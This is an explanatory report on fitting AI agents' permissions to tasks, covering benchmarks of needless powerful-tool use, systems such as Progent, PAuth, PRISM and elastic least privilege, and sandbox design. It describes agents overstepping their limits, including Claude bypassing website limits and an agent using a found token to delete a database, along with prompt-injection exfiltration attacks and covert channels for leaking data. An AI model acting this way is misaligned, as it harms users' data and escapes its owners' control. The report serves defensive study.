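Training a model to refuse harmful requests didn't reliably reduce its needless use of power. Yang and colleagues applied an existing safety-training method to two small models, and both became much safer on a test of harmful requests. On ToolPrivBench, however, one model's rate of needless power use fell only from 68.8 to 62.5 percent, and the other's rose from 50.4 to 60.7 percent. This makes sense because a request to enroll a student, for example, is harmless, and the fault lies in how the agent carries it out.

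Telling agents to follow the principle of least privilege, and to retry tools at the same level first, lowered the rates, but the effect weakened as errors accumulated. The researchers therefore trained three small Qwen models specifically for this choice:

1. Each model learned from 1,994 worked examples of an agent comparing the tools' powers and persisting with the standard ones.
2. The model then practised on new tasks and received a score for each attempt. Before small adjustments, finishing with standard tools alone earned 1 point, and using a powerful tool too early cost 1 point. Trying every standard tool before a powerful one earned 0.3.

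After the training, Qwen3-8B made a needless choice in 27.0 percent of scenarios, down from 64.9 percent. The other two models ended at 39.7 and 18.9 percent. All three kept at least 95.8 percent of their previous scores on tests of general knowledge, mathematics and tool use. The training is therefore worth having, but even the best model still made a needless choice in almost one scenario in five. The improvement may be smaller with real tools, because the practice tasks had the same design as the test, including standard tools that fail once and then work.

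An easier approach is to tell the agent how powerful each tool is. In October 2026, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues tested this in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* They ran all 544 scenarios on eight models with labels added to the tool descriptions. For a request to change an employee's manager, the standard personnel form was labeled "write, cost 3/10". A tool that used master credentials to change every company directory was labeled "administer, cost 9/10".

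The labels describing a tool's power reduced needless early use of powerful tools on every model that had a measurable problem, by up to 19.3 percentage points, which halved the rate. Labels in the same format that gave the tool's response time didn't have this effect, so the reduction came from the information about power.

With most models, however, the labels alone mainly delayed the use of a powerful tool. The agents tried each standard tool once and then used a powerful one, although a second call to any standard tool would have worked. ToolPrivBench doesn't count this as a fault, so its published rates are lower than the rate of all unnecessary use of powerful tools.

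Parkinson and colleagues also measured the share of tasks the agents finished without any powerful tool. Labels combined with an instruction to prefer the least privilege raised this share on seven of the eight models. In the best case it rose from 18.8 to 51.1 percent, so in almost half the scenarios the agent still used a powerful tool or didn't finish. The labels also have to come from someone trustworthy, since a malicious toolmaker could give a powerful tool a low number.

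Neither study tested Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, all of which were available by July 2026. The wide gap between the small models and Claude Sonnet 4.6 suggests that newer models may choose better, but these results don't show whether they do.

### How far an agent's restraint can be trusted

The problem persists with newer models. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude took unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies, with minimal real-world impact in the cases found so far. Anthropic responded in part with an external limit, cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

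Restraint makes accidents rarer but doesn't rule them out, because small rates add up over many tasks. If an agent makes a needless choice in 2.6 percent of tasks, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 did on ToolPrivBench, the chance of at least one in 100 similar tasks is 1 − 0.974¹⁰⁰, or about 93 percent. That may be acceptable if the worst outcome is a record that someone has to correct, but not if it is the loss of a production database.

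An average rate is even less reassuring against an attacker, who keeps trying scenarios until one works and then reuses it, rather than picking them at random. A model that resists most injected instructions makes this slower and more expensive, but the agent's permissions still determine how much damage a successful attack can do.

The standard tools are sufficient in every ToolPrivBench scenario, so the owner could remove the three powerful ones and the agent could still finish the task, without having to exercise restraint. But a general-purpose agent may need one of those tools for another task, so once the user has stated the task, a person or a system has to decide which tools to provide.

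## Can an agent's permissions be fitted to each task?

A person could write each task's permissions by hand. In the experiment in *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026), researchers list the actions and resources that each task may use. The agent's model can't add to the list, and the service checks every request against it before carrying it out. The check is easy to automate, but few users would write a list every time they gave an agent a task. Several recent systems therefore try to work out the limits from the task. They differ in how finely they divide permissions and in what they read before setting the limits.

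### Where a grant can be narrowed

Suppose a user asks an agent to add up this month's invoices and email the total to an accountant. The agent may start a *sub-agent*, a second agent that does part of the work. The owner could set limits at five levels:

| What the limit controls | Limit for this task | Harm it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Which tools the agent can see | No tools for paying or deleting | The agent pays or deletes an invoice |
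| Which tools it can call at this step | No email while it is reading invoices | The agent sends mail before it has a total |
| Which arguments it can give a tool | Email only to the accountant | The agent sends the invoices to a stranger |
| What data a tool returns | Dates and amounts, without suppliers' comments | A supplier's comment gives the agent instructions |
| What a sub-agent inherits | Reading invoices, but no email | A hijacked sub-agent emails someone |

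Hiding tools that a task doesn't need makes security depend less on the model. Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, point out that an agent asked to summarise a message doesn't need tools for sending, forwarding or deleting mail. If those tools are available while it reads an attacker's email, security depends on the model refusing to use them. Hiding them works only if the system also rejects calls to them, since the model could still produce their names.

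*Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) recommends that an agent write its whole plan before it reads anything untrusted, and then get only the tool that the current step requires, so it can't send email while it is using the calculator. *AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) also restricts an agent's tools step by step. With a fixed plan, an injected instruction can't add a step, but it can still corrupt the data that one step passes to the next. If the plan is to summarise a web page and email the summary to the chief executive, the email may contain the attacker's text.

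Sub-agents need their own limits. Surapani and colleagues write that in a well-designed system, authority only shrinks as one agent delegates to another. But permissions can still add up within one agent or across a group. Microsoft warns that access to email, files, support tickets or code may look low-risk on its own, but the combination lets an agent take actions that nobody approved as a whole.

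### Writing rules from the request

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) limits both which tools an agent can call and what arguments it can pass to them. Before the agent starts, a language model reads the user's request and the list of tools, and writes a *policy*, a set of rules about which calls the agent may make. An ordinary program then checks every call against the policy. It applies rules that forbid a call before rules that allow one, and blocks any call that no rule allows. The agent gets an explanation of each refusal and can try another approach.

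The request often doesn't contain enough information to write the whole policy. In one example, a user asks the agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice:

1. The first policy allows only a search for that email.
2. The email asks for a summary of the user's recent mail, posted to the user's account on Slack, a workplace messaging service. The model proposes adding tools to read mail, look up the Slack account and post messages.
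3. The agent finds the account name, and the model restricts posting to that account.
4. One of the recent emails contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to an attacker. If this fools the model that writes the policy, it proposes letting the agent send email.

Progent treats changes that add permissions differently from changes that only remove them. Let C(P) be the set of tool calls that policy P allows. A new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if

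C(P′) ⊆ C(P),

which means that P′ allows nothing that P didn't. A solver, a program that works out whether logical statements can be true, makes this comparison without using a language model. Any other change needs approval. The set of allowed calls can therefore only shrink between approvals, whatever an attacker gets the model to write.

But the solver can't distinguish the honest addition in step 2 from the malicious one in step 4. If the approver refuses every addition, that blocks the attack but also prevents the user's task from being completed.

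Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in simulated banking, Slack, travel and office accounts. With GPT-4o as the agent, Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9 to 1.0 percent. On another benchmark, ASB, the share fell from 70.3 to 3.9 percent. The agent completed about as many legitimate tasks as it did without Progent. Progent also outperformed a simpler defence in which a model picks the tools in advance. That defence has to allow or block each tool entirely, so it stopped more legitimate work and let more attacks through.

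In these tests, Progent automatically approved every addition to the policy, to imitate a careless user. The solver's guarantee therefore did not contribute to the 1.0 percent attack success rate, which was low because few attacks got past both the agent and the model that writes the policy. On AgentDojo, 2.5 percent of attacks succeeded when the first policy stayed fixed for the whole task, and none succeeded when a careful person reviewed the first policy and each addition.

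Most of the remaining failures on ASB involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. The researchers doubt that a person could tell the two apart without knowing in advance which tools to trust.

### Authorising one exact operation

A rule such as "email only the accountant" still allows many different messages. In *Beyond OAuth*, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) try to authorise only the exact operations that a request implies. OAuth is the standard way for a user to let an application act on an online account without giving it the password. If a user wants an agent to send $100 to Bob, the bank can ask only whether the agent may make transfers, not how much it may send or to whom. A spending limit wouldn't solve this, because an agent with a $500 limit could still pay $499 when the user asked for $100.

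In the PAuth system, each service determines for itself which call it should receive. Suppose a user asks an agent to check the balance on a Citi credit card and, if it is over $1,000, pay a quarter of it from a Chase account.

1. The user signs the text of the request, and both banks receive it.
2. A language model at each bank translates the text into a short program in a restricted language. From this program, ordinary software at Chase derives a *slice*, a formula for the transfer it expects. The recipient must be the Citi account, the amount must be the balance divided by four, and the balance must exceed $1,000.
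3. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns $1,200 in an *envelope*, which contains the value, a record of how it was obtained and Citi's signature.
4. The agent asks Chase to make the transfer. Chase checks the signature, confirms that 1,200 is more than 1,000, and calculates 1,200 / 4 = 300.

Chase accepts a payment of $300 to the Citi account. If the agent requests $301 or names another recipient, Chase checks with the user first. Only step 2 uses a language model, and that model can't read web pages or other outside material where an attacker could plant instructions.

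Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth with 100 tasks and 634 calls that the tasks didn't require. Some of these calls changed an amount or recipient, some used an unnecessary tool, and others skipped a condition such as a budget limit. PAuth stopped all 634 and referred them to the user. An OAuth permission for the same tools would have let through every call that changed only the amount or recipient. The researchers issued the calls directly instead of trying to trick an agent into making them, so the result doesn't depend on an attacker's skill.

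Whether an honest task runs without a question to the user depends on how the user words the request. With the original wording, 71 of the 100 tasks did. The other 29 requests left out a detail or referred to something the agent would have to look up. After the researchers rewrote those requests, all 100 tasks ran without interruption. For example, they added the new amount, $1,200, to a request to check and update the rent payment.

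The rewritten request therefore contains the answer the agent was supposed to find. In practice, the agent would look up the missing detail and propose a new wording for the user to sign. A hijacked agent could propose the attacker's account number, and the user would have to notice it. Sharma and colleagues do state that PAuth has to trust the user to review every request carefully.

PAuth also can't predict text that a language model has to write, such as a summary, so an argument containing such text always leads to a question. PAuth is therefore better suited to payments than to correspondence. Every service has to see the text of the request, and either the service or a trusted program in front of it has to run the checks. The translation costs between $0.002 and $0.038 per task, depending on the model.

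### Testing which tools a task needs

Because activity logs are an unreliable guide to which permissions a job needs, Luo, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, remove tools instead and see whether the agent can still finish. They run sample tasks in a test environment that they can reset after each attempt. In simplified form, the necessity of a tool t is

N(t) = Pr(success with t) − Pr(success without t).

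In one case, an assistant with 47 tools had to find a failed software release in the logs and file a bug report. With all the tools, it succeeded 93 percent of the time. Removing the tool that read files from cloud storage cut this to 5 percent, and removing the tool that created bug reports cut it to 8 percent. Removing the tool that ran commands on the computer made no measurable difference, although the assistant had used it in 31 percent of its runs. Without that tool, the assistant read a copy of the logs from cloud storage.

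Whether a task needs a tool depends on which other tools are available. If either of two tools would do, each looks unnecessary while the other is there. PRISM therefore also removes several tools at once. There are too many combinations to try them all, so it makes 512 test runs on each benchmark and trains a model to predict the results of the rest. The predictions were right 88.7 percent of the time when one or two tools were missing, but only 81.4 percent when 20 to 40 percent of the tools remained. The second case is closer to the number of tools that PRISM eventually grants.

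PRISM then groups similar tasks into roles, each with its own set of tools. On average it created 6.7 roles with 9.9 tools each, compared with the 45.7 tools an agent had before. A separate model reads each new request and assigns it a role. If the model's confidence is low, the agent gets only the tools that the two likeliest roles have in common, and the user must approve any others. This happened in 6.8 percent of sessions.

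On 325 tasks from three benchmarks, agents with these roles succeeded 78.2 percent of the time, compared with 79.4 percent for agents with every tool. In 486 attempted injections from AgentDojo, the share in which the agent took at least one high-risk action fell from 58.2 to 6.1 percent. Most of the remaining failures occurred when the task required permission to change something. PRISM limits only which tools an agent can use, so an agent allowed to file bug reports can put anything in them.

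These results may be optimistic for real use. The test environments return a narrower range of responses than real services do, and tools that seem unnecessary in the tests may matter elsewhere. The roles also go out of date if people start giving the agent new kinds of tasks.

### Comparing the results

| | Progent | PAuth | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for the limits | The request, then tool results | The signed request | Test runs on sample tasks, then the request |
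| What it checks | Tool and arguments | Tool, arguments and where their values came from | Tool |
| Test of security | AgentDojo and ASB | 634 calls outside the task | 486 injections from AgentDojo |
| Attacks that succeeded | 39.9% → 1.0% and 70.3% → 3.9% | None without the user's approval | 58.2% → 6.1% |
| Honest tasks | About as many completed as before | 71 of 100 ran without a question, or all 100 after rewording | 79.4% → 78.2% completed |

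The table doesn't show which system is safest, because the tests counted different things. Luo and colleagues also tested Progent and found that the agent carried out a high-risk action in 20.5 percent of the injections, far above the 1.0 percent that Shi and colleagues reported. But Luo and colleagues counted any high-risk action, whether or not the attacker succeeded, and they used other models. They also wrote one policy template for each type of task, whereas Progent normally has a model write a policy for each request. Their result is therefore weak evidence against Progent as designed, though it does suggest that the protection depends heavily on who or what writes the policy.

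### When the limits are wrong

A user's request is usually trustworthy, but it seldom mentions everything the agent will need. The agent can find the rest as it works, but an attacker may have written some of what it finds. A system that sets the agent's permissions from the request alone will therefore block some legitimate work, but using tool results as well gives attackers a way to influence those permissions.

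*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile text in a tool result may lead Progent to relax its rules when it updates a policy. A model first decides, without seeing the tool result, whether an update might be necessary, which removes one opportunity for an attack. If it decides that one might be, it has to read the result to write the new policy. The solver then identifies every permission the new policy adds, but this helps only if someone refuses the bad ones.

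Shi and colleagues tried three attacks aimed at the updates, including one that told the model to allow all tools. The attacks raised the success rate only slightly, which is encouraging, but this was probably a milder test than the one by Nasr and colleagues.

Iyer and Babu's system hides a high-risk tool until there is a record of authorisation, such as a confirmed recipient for an email. Its protection depends heavily on where that record comes from. In their tests, injected instructions never led to a call to a hidden tool as long as only trusted steps could create the record, but the defence failed when the text of an email could create it.

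Limits can also be wrong when nobody is attacking. PRISM assigned the wrong role to 5.4 percent of tasks, which lowered the success rate by 0.8 percentage points. Luo and colleagues also varied how many failed tasks PRISM allowed in exchange for fewer permissions. As the success rate rose from 76.4 to 79.1 percent, the share of high-risk tools that an attacker could reach from the best starting point rose from 14.2 to 21.8 percent.

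Sharma and colleagues argue that a mistranslation in PAuth would nearly always cause an unnecessary question rather than a security breach. An attacker's payment would get through only if the mistaken formula happened to match its amount and recipient. This seems right for random mistakes. But if the agent and the bank use similar models, both could misread an ambiguous request in the same way, and the bank would then accept a payment the user never intended. Sharma and colleagues set this problem aside by assuming requests are unambiguous.

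Even correct limits don't prevent harm that falls within them. If the task is to book a hotel, an attacker can write a listing that persuades the agent to pick the wrong hotel, and every tool call will stay within the limits. Shi and colleagues left two attacks of this kind out of their AgentDojo tests because Progent isn't meant to stop them.

### How often to ask the user

When a system can't tell whether a task needs more permission, it usually asks the user. Parkinson and colleagues doubt that this works well, and they cite one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93 percent of permission prompts.

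That number alone doesn't show that users approve too much. If one prompt in a thousand were dangerous, perfectly careful users would approve 99.9 percent of prompts. Whether users refuse the dangerous prompts matters more, and most testers in Anthropic's experiment with Claude Code didn't refuse them.

One alternative is to have software review most of the requests, as Claude Code's auto mode does, though Parkinson and colleagues caution that attackers can also subvert a language model that monitors an agent. Another alternative is to ask the user less often. In Progent's tests on AgentDojo, only 6 percent of policy updates added permissions and so needed approval. With PAuth, the user checks one request instead of every call, and 44 of its 100 test tasks involved at least three calls. PAuth's remaining questions are also easier to answer, because "transfer $301 to this account?" is more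 specific than "allow transfers?"

Microsoft recommends keeping an agent's standing permissions minimal, adding others for a limited time when a task needs them, and withdrawing those automatically when the task ends. It notes that temporary access with no way to expire becomes permanent in practice. It also recommends requiring additional approval for high-impact actions, such as deleting or exporting data and changing permissions.

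### Elastic least privilege

Parkinson and colleagues' own proposal, *elastic least privilege*, adds a price to this kind of temporary access. It doesn't try to predict exactly what a task will need. A trusted program called the issuer hands out the agent's credentials and applies the following limits:

- The *baseline* is the small set of permissions that the agent always holds.
- The *envelope* is the most it can obtain unless its owner changes the policy.
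- The *ceiling* rules out certain permissions and combinations at any price.
- A *lease* sets an expiry time for each permission above the baseline.
- The *budget* pays for those permissions by the minute and refills over time. If it runs out, the issuer withdraws everything above the baseline.

The idea of charging for access is older than AI agents. In 2004 JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, proposed measuring access to secret documents in tokens. One token would represent the risk of letting an average person with a Secret clearance read one document on a screen for a day. Later researchers worried that such schemes would burden people with constant decisions about spending tokens. An agent doesn't get tired of making these decisions, but it has no personal reason to save tokens, so the issuer has to enforce the budget.

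Parkinson and colleagues suggest weighting each permission by what it lets the agent do, with 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering, which means changing settings or other people's permissions. More powerful permissions also expire sooner. In their example, a permission lasts at most 60 minutes divided by its weight, so an agent can hold a read permission for up to an hour but a write permission for only up to 20 minutes.

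The price also rises as the agent gets closer to a forbidden combination. The proposal uses the three properties in Meta's Rule of Two: untrusted input, sensitive data, and the ability to change things or communicate externally. Let φ be the fraction of these properties that the session already has, counting any that the new permission would add. The issuer multiplies the price by

s = 1 / (1 − φ).

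With one property, φ = 1/3 and s = 1.5. With two, φ = 2/3 and s = 3. With all three, the multiplier s would be infinite, and the issuer refuses the request. A property stays with the session after the permission that introduced it expires, because the agent may still remember what it read.

Before any surcharge for repeated requests, the price per minute is s times the total weight of the permissions above the baseline.

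### The GitHub example

Parkinson and colleagues apply this to a coding assistant whose user maintains a public repository, A, contributes to another public one, D, and owns 48 private ones. A classic GitHub token would give the assistant access to all 50. Under the elastic scheme, the assistant's baseline permission is to read the issues in A and D. Anyone can write a public issue, so every session starts with untrusted input.

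The envelope includes reading and writing code in all 50 repositories and opening pull requests, which propose changes to a project. The ceiling forbids deletion, administrative changes and combining all three properties. The budget holds up to 600 units and refills at 5 units per minute.

| Permissions above the baseline | Multiplier | Sum of weights | Units per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read A's code | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
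| Read and write A's code | 3 | 1 + 3 = 4 | 12 |
| Read one private repository | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Read a private repository and write to a public one | none | none | refused |

Suppose the user asks the assistant to fix a failing build in A. It reads the code for six minutes and then requests write access. A surcharge for repeated requests raises the total price from 12 to about 14 units per minute. Six minutes later it has delivered the fix, and it gives up both permissions. The task costs

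6 × 1.5 + 6 × 14 = 93 units.

If the assistant had taken both permissions at the start and held them for 20 minutes, its total would have been 20 × 12 = 240 units, and it would have had write access for more than three times as long.

Later, the user asks for a summary of the issues in D. One issue contains an injected instruction to collect the user's private code and publish it. The assistant starts requesting access to one private repository per minute. The surcharge on each request is based on how recent the earlier ones were:

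h = 1 + 0.25 × Σ 2^(−m/30),

where m is the number of minutes since each earlier request. This multiplies the price of the first private repository by 1.16 and that of the eighth by 2.97. The total price climbs from 3.5 to 49.3 units per minute.

The issuer grants a permission only if the budget would last at least ten minutes at the new rate, so it refuses the assistant's request for a ninth repository. The owner receives a single question, which eventually covers 22 private repositories and looks suspicious for a task that only involves summarising issues. About ten minutes after the assistant requests the ninth repository, the budget runs out and the issuer withdraws the other eight.

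The assistant also tries twice to open a pull request on D, which would let it publish the code, and the issuer refuses both times. By the second attempt, the assistant has lost access to the private repositories, but the session has already handled sensitive data.

Here the ceiling, not the budget, prevents the theft. The budget limits the assistant to eight of the 48 private repositories, but the assistant has access to each for 11 to 18 minutes, and copying a repository can take seconds. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that the budget limits exposure, not harm. They suggest that the ceiling should cover any permission whose misuse would be irreversible, or that a person should approve each use.

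Over any period, the sum of each permission's weight times the minutes the agent holds it can't exceed the starting budget plus the refill and any extra units the owner approves. If an agent starts an hour with a full budget of 600 units, gets a refill of 5 units per minute and receives no extra units, the limit is 600 + 60 × 5 = 900 units. Delays in withdrawing permissions could push the actual total somewhat higher.

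The ceiling also blocks legitimate work. To move code from a private repository to a public one, the assistant has to read sensitive data and write publicly, and its sessions already contain untrusted input. The owner would have to approve an exception or have a trusted program clean the code before another session publishes it.

### What remains untested

Elastic least privilege has been proposed but not tested in an experiment. Parkinson and colleagues produced the example with a short simulation, using numbers they chose to illustrate how the system would behave. Nobody has shown that real agents would finish their tasks within such a budget, or that they would look for permissions that use less of it.

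The experiment with tool labels tested part of the idea, because agents saw costs but had no enforced budget. In a smaller test on 100 scenarios, Parkinson and colleagues varied the labels. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, labelling tools only as "read", "write" or "administer" had no measurable effect, but labelling them as low, medium or high cost reduced needless early use of powerful tools by 23 percentage points. Numerical costs still helped when 30 percent of them were random. This suggests that a rough scale may be enough, which helps because the weights of 1, 3 and 9 are largely arbitrary.

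Visible costs might also make an agent less likely to finish its work. With the cost labels, Llama-3.1-8B completed 45.2 percent of the tasks, down from 82.0 percent. It often called tools that didn't exist. Irrelevant labels also lowered its completion rate, but by less. Most of the other models completed nearly as many tasks as before, or more.

Some of the tools for fitting permissions to a task already exist. GitHub can give an application tokens that expire after an hour and grant only specified permissions on specified repositories. Ending access sooner would require a way to withdraw a token early, or an intermediary program that holds the token and checks each request.

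The hardest condition to meet is that everything the agent can do must go through the issuer. The issuer can charge for and withdraw only the permissions it has granted. At PocketOS, an issuer might have given the coding agent only a short lease on the staging environment, but the agent could still have found the account token in a file and sent it directly to Railway.

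## What can a sandbox contain, and what must it let through?

An issuer can't control a token that an agent finds in a file, but a sandbox can keep the agent away from the file. A *sandbox* limits which files, programs and network addresses the code inside it can reach. Nobody has to predict the agent's steps, because everything outside the sandbox is out of reach for every task. However, most useful tasks need something from outside.

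### How the walls work

An ordinary operating system checks only whether the user's account may open a file or use the network. A sandbox adds narrower limits for one program:

- Files: the program can open only certain directories, and it may be able to read some of them without being able to change them.
- Processes: it can't control programs outside the sandbox, and every program it starts has the same limits.
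- Network: it has no direct connection. Its only link leads to a *proxy*, a program outside the sandbox that forwards traffic to approved addresses and refuses the rest.

Sandboxes vary in strength, and Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes three. Code that the Claude chatbot writes runs in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers. Claude Code, which works on a developer's own machine, uses limits built into the operating system. Claude Cowork, an assistant for office work, launched inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own kernel and files. On the real computer, that virtual machine can access only the folder the user has picked and Claude's settings folder.

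File and network limits depend on each other. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that an agent with unrestricted network access could send out the user's SSH keys, which give access to other machines. An agent that could write to any file could get network access by tampering with the rest of the system.

A sandbox's limits apply whatever the reason for the agent's behaviour. In an exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine work. One step was to read a file of Amazon cloud credentials and send the contents to an outside address. Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 runs. A filter for injected instructions had nothing to detect, because the instruction came from the user. A sandbox that blocked access to either the file or the address would have stopped all 24.

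### What each opening brings with it

Let W be the effects an agent can cause inside the walls, and let Oᵢ be the effects it can cause through its i-th opening to the outside. Its authority is then at least

W ∪ O₁ ∪ O₂ ∪ … ∪ Oₙ.

Stronger walls don't shrink any Oᵢ, which depends on the service at the other end of the opening and the credential the agent presents there. The agent's authority can also exceed this union, because openings can combine just as permissions can.

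Suppose a company puts a coding agent in a container with a copy of its online shop's code and the tools to test it. The container has no network connection, so the worst the agent can do is ruin the copy. Then the company asks the agent to put a corrected version of the shop online. The container now needs a network route to the hosting service and a deployment credential that lets the agent install new versions. Like Railway's project tokens, this credential also allows other operations in the same environment, including deleting storage.

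| What the agent might do | Sealed container | Container with the deployment credential |
|---|---|---|
| Read or change other files on the developer's machine | Impossible | Impossible |
| Control other programs on that machine | Impossible | Impossible |
| Connect directly to a stranger's server | Impossible | Impossible |
| Delete the shop's stored data | Impossible | Possible, because the credential allows it |
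| Publish the shop's source code | Impossible | Possible, by installing a version that displays it |
| Send customers' data to a stranger | Impossible | Possible, by installing a version that sends it |

The container still protects the developer's machine, but not the shop. A narrower credential that only allowed installing new versions of this one service would still leave the shop's data exposed. The new version runs outside the container with the shop's own access to its database, so the agent could write a version that deletes the data. Permission to install code works like the take right that the deployment program had over the monitoring service.

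Some openings in a sandbox give an agent broad access even though they look much smaller than a deployment credential. Docker, a common program for running containers, accepts commands through a local connection point called a socket. Anthropic warns in its documentation for Claude Code's sandbox that access to this socket effectively gives access to the whole machine. Similarly, an agent that can write to a shell's startup file can add a command that will run outside the sandbox when the user next opens a terminal.

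Even the project folder is an opening in the sandbox, because a coding agent has to be able to change the code there, and the developer will probably run that code outside the sandbox eventually.

### The confinement problem

An agent doesn't need a powerful credential to leak data. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer could run someone else's program on private data and be sure that it would not pass the data to its owner. The program has to receive the data to do its job, so restricting what it can read isn't enough. Lampson sorted the ways out into three kinds:

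- *Storage channels* are places where the program can write something that another program reads, such as a temporary file.
- *Legitimate channels* are outputs the program is supposed to have. Lampson's example is the bill for the service. The owner must get a copy, and the program can encode information in it.
- *Covert channels* are side effects that nobody meant as a way of communicating. The program can vary how heavily it uses the processor and the disk, and another program on the same computer can read the pattern from changes in the computer's speed.

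It can be hard to recognise everything that a program could use as storage. Some systems refuse to let one program write to a file while another is reading it. A confined program that is only allowed to read a file can then send one bit by opening the file or leaving it closed. Its owner's program reads the bit by trying to open the same file for writing, which fails if the confined program has it open. With two more files to signal when each bit is ready and when it has been received, the programs can exchange any amount of data.

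Total isolation would prevent all this, but Lampson considered it impractical, because even a request to the operating system can leak information. The alternative has two main rules. Any program that the confined program calls must be trusted or also confined. The second rule, which Lampson called *masking*, is that the customer must determine what the confined program puts into its legitimate and covert channels. For example, the customer could compute the bill from published prices, and the operating system could slow the program down so that its speed revealed nothing.

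According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner replied in 1975 that designers could close the storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency, but that closing the covert ones seemed to require an unreasonable sacrifice. For customers who can accept some leakage, Lampson had already suggested the less demanding option of limiting how fast the covert channels can carry data.

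Whether a slow leak is acceptable depends on the size of the secret, because slowing a channel protects a large database much better than it protects a password or an encryption key. At one bit per second, a gigabyte of customer records would take about 250 years to leak, but a 256-bit key would take just over four minutes.

With AI agents, legitimate channels are probably the harder ones to close. Lampson's program returns its results only to the customer, and its bill can have a simple, fixed form. But an agent's job is often to send an email or a new version of a website to a third party, and the user can't dictate the contents in advance without doing the work themselves. An agent can also encode data in its choice among permitted actions, as Claude did when it spelled out a user's name by following links.

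### Sandboxes in coding agents

Claude Code at first asked for approval before it changed a file, ran most commands or used the network. Anthropic found that the more of these requests users saw, the less attention they paid to them. It then added a sandbox in which commands can read files and write inside the project folder but have no network access by default. Commands that stay within those limits mostly run without approval. Permission prompts fell by 84 percent.

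That figure measures interruptions, not harm, and fewer prompts are an improvement only if the sandbox restricts the right things. By default, sandboxed commands can read almost the entire computer, including files that contain credentials. Users can block particular files, but Anthropic provides no built-in list of credentials to block, so protecting them depends on someone remembering where they are.

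A sandbox with these defaults might not have saved PocketOS's database. The agent could still have found the token in the unrelated file. Unless someone had already approved Railway's address, the agent's first attempt to contact it would have triggered an approval prompt, but a developer whose company runs on Railway might well have said yes. The proxy would then have let the deletion through, because it normally checks only the destination's name and can't read the contents of an encrypted request.

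Claude Code's sandbox is off by default and covers only shell commands. The agent's built-in tools for reading and editing files follow separate permission rules. Local tool servers and *hooks*, which are commands that run automatically at set moments, have the user's full access. This does not satisfy Lampson's rule about calling other programs unless the user trusts all of those servers and hooks. Anthropic recommends running the whole Claude Code process in a container or virtual machine if all of it needs to be isolated.

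By design, when a command fails because of the sandbox, the agent may also ask to run it again outside. The user can turn this option off, but some ordinary tools, including Docker, don't work inside the sandbox, so a developer who needs them has to make some exception.

In Claude Cowork's first design, the entire agent ran inside the virtual machine, and no program outside could grant it an exception. But whenever the virtual machine failed to start, the whole product stopped working. So Anthropic moved the part that runs the agent out of the virtual machine and kept only code execution inside, a change it says had little effect on security. It also moved local tool servers out, partly because some of them have to work with programs on the user's computer.

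Isolation also makes monitoring harder for defenders. The virtual machine that kept Cowork isolated from the rest of the computer also prevented companies' security software from monitoring activity inside it. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but concedes that this isn't equivalent to live monitoring.

### Credentials that stay outside

If an agent needs a credential only to make requests, the credential itself doesn't have to enter the sandbox. Claude Code can *mask* it:

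1. The sandboxed command sees a meaningless placeholder where the credential would be.
2. It sends a request containing the placeholder.
3. The proxy outside the sandbox checks the destination and, if the user has allowed the credential to go there, replaces the placeholder with the real value.

An attacker who persuades the agent to print or send out the credential gets only the placeholder, which is useless elsewhere and changes with each session. This helps because a real token, if stolen, may work for months from anywhere.

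The agent can still use the credential. If a masked token permits deleting a volume, the agent's request to delete one will reach the service with the real token attached. Masking keeps the credential secret but does not reduce the agent's authority while it is connected.

The proxy also has to check what the request does. The web version of Claude Code has such a proxy for git, the program developers use to store and share versions of their code. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Adds Sandboxing and Web Access to Claude Code* (2025), the agent works on a copy of the repository in a virtual machine and has a limited credential that only the proxy accepts. When the agent tries to upload its changes, the proxy checks that they are going to the branch, or line of development, set for the task. It attaches the real GitHub token and forwards the request only if they are. The developer can review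 the branch before merging it into the project.

This proxy is a deputy like OpenSSH's monitor. The GitHub token might allow changes to every branch, but the agent's authority through the proxy is close to its mandate. This works well for git because a program can easily check which branch an upload is for. In the online shop, a proxy could check that the agent was installing a new version and not deleting storage, but it couldn't determine whether the new version was malicious.

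### Lists of approved sites

An approved address can give an agent far more authority than the person who approved it had in mind. Cowork needs to contact Anthropic's own servers, so `api.anthropic.com` was on its list. An outside researcher reported an attack that used this address:

1. The attacker gets a file into the user's folder that contains hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's own Anthropic account.
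2. Claude follows the instructions, reads other files in the folder and uploads them with the attacker's key.
3. The proxy sees an approved address and lets the upload through.

The files ended up in the attacker's account even though the virtual machine worked as designed. Anthropic concluded that an approved address is better understood as a "capability grant", because it allows everything anyone can do at that address. Anthropic then added another proxy, which forwards requests to Anthropic only if they carry that session's token. Anthropic remarks that the failure was in the part it had written itself, not in the well-tested virtual machine software.

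A broad address such as `github.com` is even riskier, because it gives access to millions of strangers' projects as well as the user's own. The same kind of proxy would have to identify the account and project each request concerned.

A browser agent needs even more addresses, and not all of them can be known at the start. In the approach Google's Chrome team described in December 2025, for each task Chrome keeps one set of sites that the agent may read and a smaller set where it may also click and type. Before Chrome adds a site, a separate check that doesn't see web page content determines whether the site is relevant to the task. If a page includes a frame from a site outside both sets, Chrome can withhold that frame from the model.

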